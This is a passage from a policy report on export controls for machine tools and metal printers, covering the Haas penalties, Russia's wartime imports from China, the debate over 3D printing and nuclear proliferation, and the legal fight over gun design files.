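| Commerce | 41 sales of spare parts to listed organisations, 32 in China and nine in Russia | About $29,254 | $1.5 million |

The penalties were about 20 times the value of the goods, or more if more than one agency counted some of the same sales. Other builders should notice penalties that large. But the value of the goods understates how useful they were to the customers, because a cheap spare part can keep an expensive mill running.

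None of the parts in the Commerce case was on the control list. They needed a licence only because the buyers were on the Entity List, so a technical threshold would have missed all 41 sales. In the Treasury case, many of the customers were not on a sanctions list themselves, but listed organisations owned at least half of each one. Haas had not looked closely enough at who owned seven of the eight customers. Screening software can find an exact name quickly, but tracing owners takes more work.

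Haas sells some machines on instalment plans, and these shut down if a payment is late and the customer has no unlock code. OFAC found that the seven machines would eventually have stopped without the codes. Haas therefore already had a way to disable them, which it had built to collect debts, but its Russian distributor got the codes from Haas's own systems and staff. The distributor obtained the last code on March 22, 2022, 19 days after Haas ended their contract.

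Haas has since bought screening software that checks ownership and begun adding tools that track a machine's location, similar to the relocation locks on some Japanese mills. The settlements do not establish how many machines reached Russia after the invasion. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukrainian analysts presented evidence in 2023 that the distributor was still supplying Haas products, while Haas said it had complied with the law and stopped direct business with Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security found inaccurate export filings, some for shipments made after the new controls took effect on February 24, 2022, which leaves some doubt about how carefully the company had been monitoring its exports.

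### Russia's wartime imports

Most Western and Japanese builders stopped selling directly to Russia in 2022, and Chinese companies replaced much of the supply. Customs filings analysed by the Financial Times show that Chinese shipments of CNC machine tools to Russia grew from about $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023. China's share of Russia's imports of these machines rose from 12% to 57%. Some Western machines and controllers also continued to reach Russia.

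So Russia could still get machine tools despite the controls. The controls may have denied it some of the most precise models, but customs values don't show whether a Chinese mill could do the same work as the German or Japanese one it replaced. If it couldn't, a factory might have had to accept looser tolerances, scrap more parts or redesign a component.

The evidence that controls raised costs is better. A 2025 analysis from the Bank of Finland found that the prices Russia paid for export-controlled goods from China rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods that China sold elsewhere. If that average applied to a $150,000 mill, the Russian buyer would have paid about $280,000, or an extra $2.6 million for 20 mills. That increase would probably deter a small criminal group, but it would not deter a government at war.

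Delay can matter more to a state than money. Suppose a factory plans to run those mills for three years and smuggling makes them arrive nine months late. The factory loses a quarter of the mills' planned output if the war ends when those three years are up, but only 7.5% of ten years' output if the war lasts that long. The same delay would reduce output less if the factory had ordered the mills early or could run older ones on a night shift.

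Export controls cannot take back the foreign machines Russia had before the invasion, but governments can make them harder to maintain by blocking spare parts, controllers and unlock codes. The Haas case suggests that companies and governments had a real chance to do this but were slow to take it.

### Whether printers could spread nuclear weapons and missiles

Concern about metal printers began well before 2B910. In *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, Volpe and Kroenig (2015) described getting the parts as one of the hardest steps in building a nuclear weapon. Buying specialised parts abroad can alert foreign governments. Volpe and Kroenig argued that a country with a printer and the right files could make many of these parts at home, quickly and with little skill, and that this would be much easier to hide. They called for new international agreements, updated control lists and technical safeguards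 before the danger fully developed.

Nelson (2015), in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, replied a month later that ordinary weapons were the more immediate problem, since people were already printing guns. She pointed out that printed metal parts need a lot of finishing, which takes expertise, and that existing controls already covered some of the essential materials. But she agreed that printing was changing proliferation, and she worried most that designs were becoming digital, because the regimes had more experience controlling objects than information.

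Kelley (2017), in *Is Three-Dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?*, is more sceptical. A nuclear engineer who had worked in the American weapons programme and later as a director at the International Atomic Energy Agency, Kelley concluded that printing gives a country or group no advantage in most cases. Printed metal is generally weaker than forged or rolled metal, so it is poorly suited to the most heavily stressed parts. A state that can develop a reliable printing process probably has good conventional factories too. A small group that wants a single weapon would make its task harder by inventing a new way to produce it.

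Kelley made an exception for some supporting equipment in nuclear plants, where printing could help a state get around controls on finished parts. He recommended watching sales of the special metal powders this would require. Powder sales are more practical to monitor than printer sales because the powders have fewer uses and a buyer has to keep ordering them.

Brockmann and Kelley reached similar conclusions about nuclear weapons in 2018 but were more concerned about missiles. Aerospace companies were already printing demanding metal parts, and much of that experience carries over to missiles. Later events support this distinction. Rocket Lab has for years launched satellites on rockets whose engines are largely printed, whereas no publicly known nuclear weapons programme has depended on printing. Brockmann's 2021 follow-up for SIPRI dealt with missiles and other uncrewed delivery systems.

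A 2017 post on the PRIF Blog, from a Frankfurt peace research institute, took a position between the two sides. It dismissed the idea of printing a complete bomb but said the technology should be watched carefully. In 2023, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Additive Manufacturing Fact Sheet* still described a proliferation concern as possible "in the coming years". The absence of a known case does not refute Volpe and Kroenig, who were warning about the future, but it does count against their claim that printing would need little skill. If that were true, interested states should have found printing attractive by now.

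AI could weaken one of the sceptics' arguments. Developing a printing process takes many rounds of choosing settings, making a sample and finding out why it failed. AI can help choose the settings and diagnose the failures, but someone would still have to make and test the samples, and get materials that governments already control.

### Gun files as exports

The United States has also tried to use export law against design files. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to remove the files for its Liberator pistol from the internet. At the time, guns and the technical data for making them were on the US Munitions List. The department reasoned that posting such a file online may count as exporting it, because people abroad can download it. Defense Distributed complied, but by then many people had copies.

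The company sued in 2015, arguing that the government was violating its rights to free speech and to bear arms. It failed to get an early order allowing publication. In 2018 the government unexpectedly settled and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked that permission before it had much effect.

In January 2020 the government issued rules moving many ordinary guns from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. This could have ended controls on the files, because Commerce rules normally do not cover information that anyone can read. The Commerce Department therefore wrote an exception. A drawing in a library book still needs no licence, but a file posted online does if it is ready for a printer or CNC machine to use in making a gun or its frame or receiver. The rule's listed formats include G-code.

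Another judge blocked the transfer of the gun files in March 2020, but the rest of the move went ahead. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2021, ruling that Congress had not allowed courts to review this type of change. Commerce has regulated the files since then. Fully automatic guns stayed on the Munitions List.

The exception concerns exports, so it doesn't forbid one American from giving a file to another. A website can comply by checking that its users are in the United States. These checks may still reduce casual downloading because they make the site less convenient. The exception does little about foreign websites beyond the reach of American law.

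Technical safeguards on files have similar limits. Tabirian and Bradley (2015), in *3-D-Printing Nuke Safeguards Pondered*, report that experts at a Washington panel discussed files that would destroy themselves after use. This could help an arms company that sends a design to a trusted supplier, much as Ghazi Asgar and colleagues' system protects commercial designs, but it would not help when someone wants to share a file publicly.

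Know-how is even harder to control. Under the regimes' definition, "technology" includes the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and a company can export it by email or over the telephone. An AI model could in principle give a foreign user the same information. The AI company would have trouble telling whether the model had revealed something controlled or the user had put together public facts that need no licence. Restricting access to the model, as the United States briefly did with Claude Fable 5, avoids that problem but cuts off many harmless users.

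### Misuse at home, remote access and Chinese suppliers

Export controls do little to stop someone who buys a printer and uses it in the same country. New York's and California's laws on file screening address that case, as do ordinary gun laws. Even an imported $199 plastic printer would escape control, because it falls far below all of the exporting country's thresholds. China could in theory require a licence for each of the millions of printers it ships, but its officials would know less about an American hobbyist than the shop that sold the printer would.

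Remote access creates a different gap, because a foreign customer can send a file to a contract manufacturer in the United States without the machine being exported. The manufacturer must still check whether the finished part needs a licence before shipping it abroad, as Xometry already does. But a part that is not on any control list can usually be exported without one.

The customer might also have someone collect the part inside the United States, so there may be no export. Export controls on AI chips have a similar problem, because foreign customers can rent the chips through the cloud. Renting a mill is less useful than renting a chip, since the result is a physical object that someone must collect. A government could require contract manufacturers to verify foreign customers even when the parts stay in the country, which would combine an export rule with a know-your-customer rule.

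The growth of Chinese production is the most serious problem for controls on the machines themselves. When the United States and its allies made nearly all the best machine tools, buyers they jointly refused to supply had few alternatives. China is now the largest exporter. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has therefore agreed to control machine tools with nuclear uses, but it is not a member of Wassenaar. Russia's experience since 2022 shows how quickly Chinese builders can replace other suppliers when their government allows it.

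American law can apply to foreign-made machines that contain enough American parts or depend on certain American technology. This gives the United States some influence over Chinese builders that still buy Western controllers or drives. Using this influence too widely would encourage them to switch to Chinese components, which would end it.

Western controls are therefore likely to work best where Chinese machines are still clearly worse, such as in machining to the tightest tolerances and in the newest metal printers. China's cooperation would extend the controls to far more machines. China might agree to restrict sales to terrorist groups or new nuclear weapons programmes, which threaten it too. It has much less reason to help keep advanced machines from its own factories or from countries it regards as partners.
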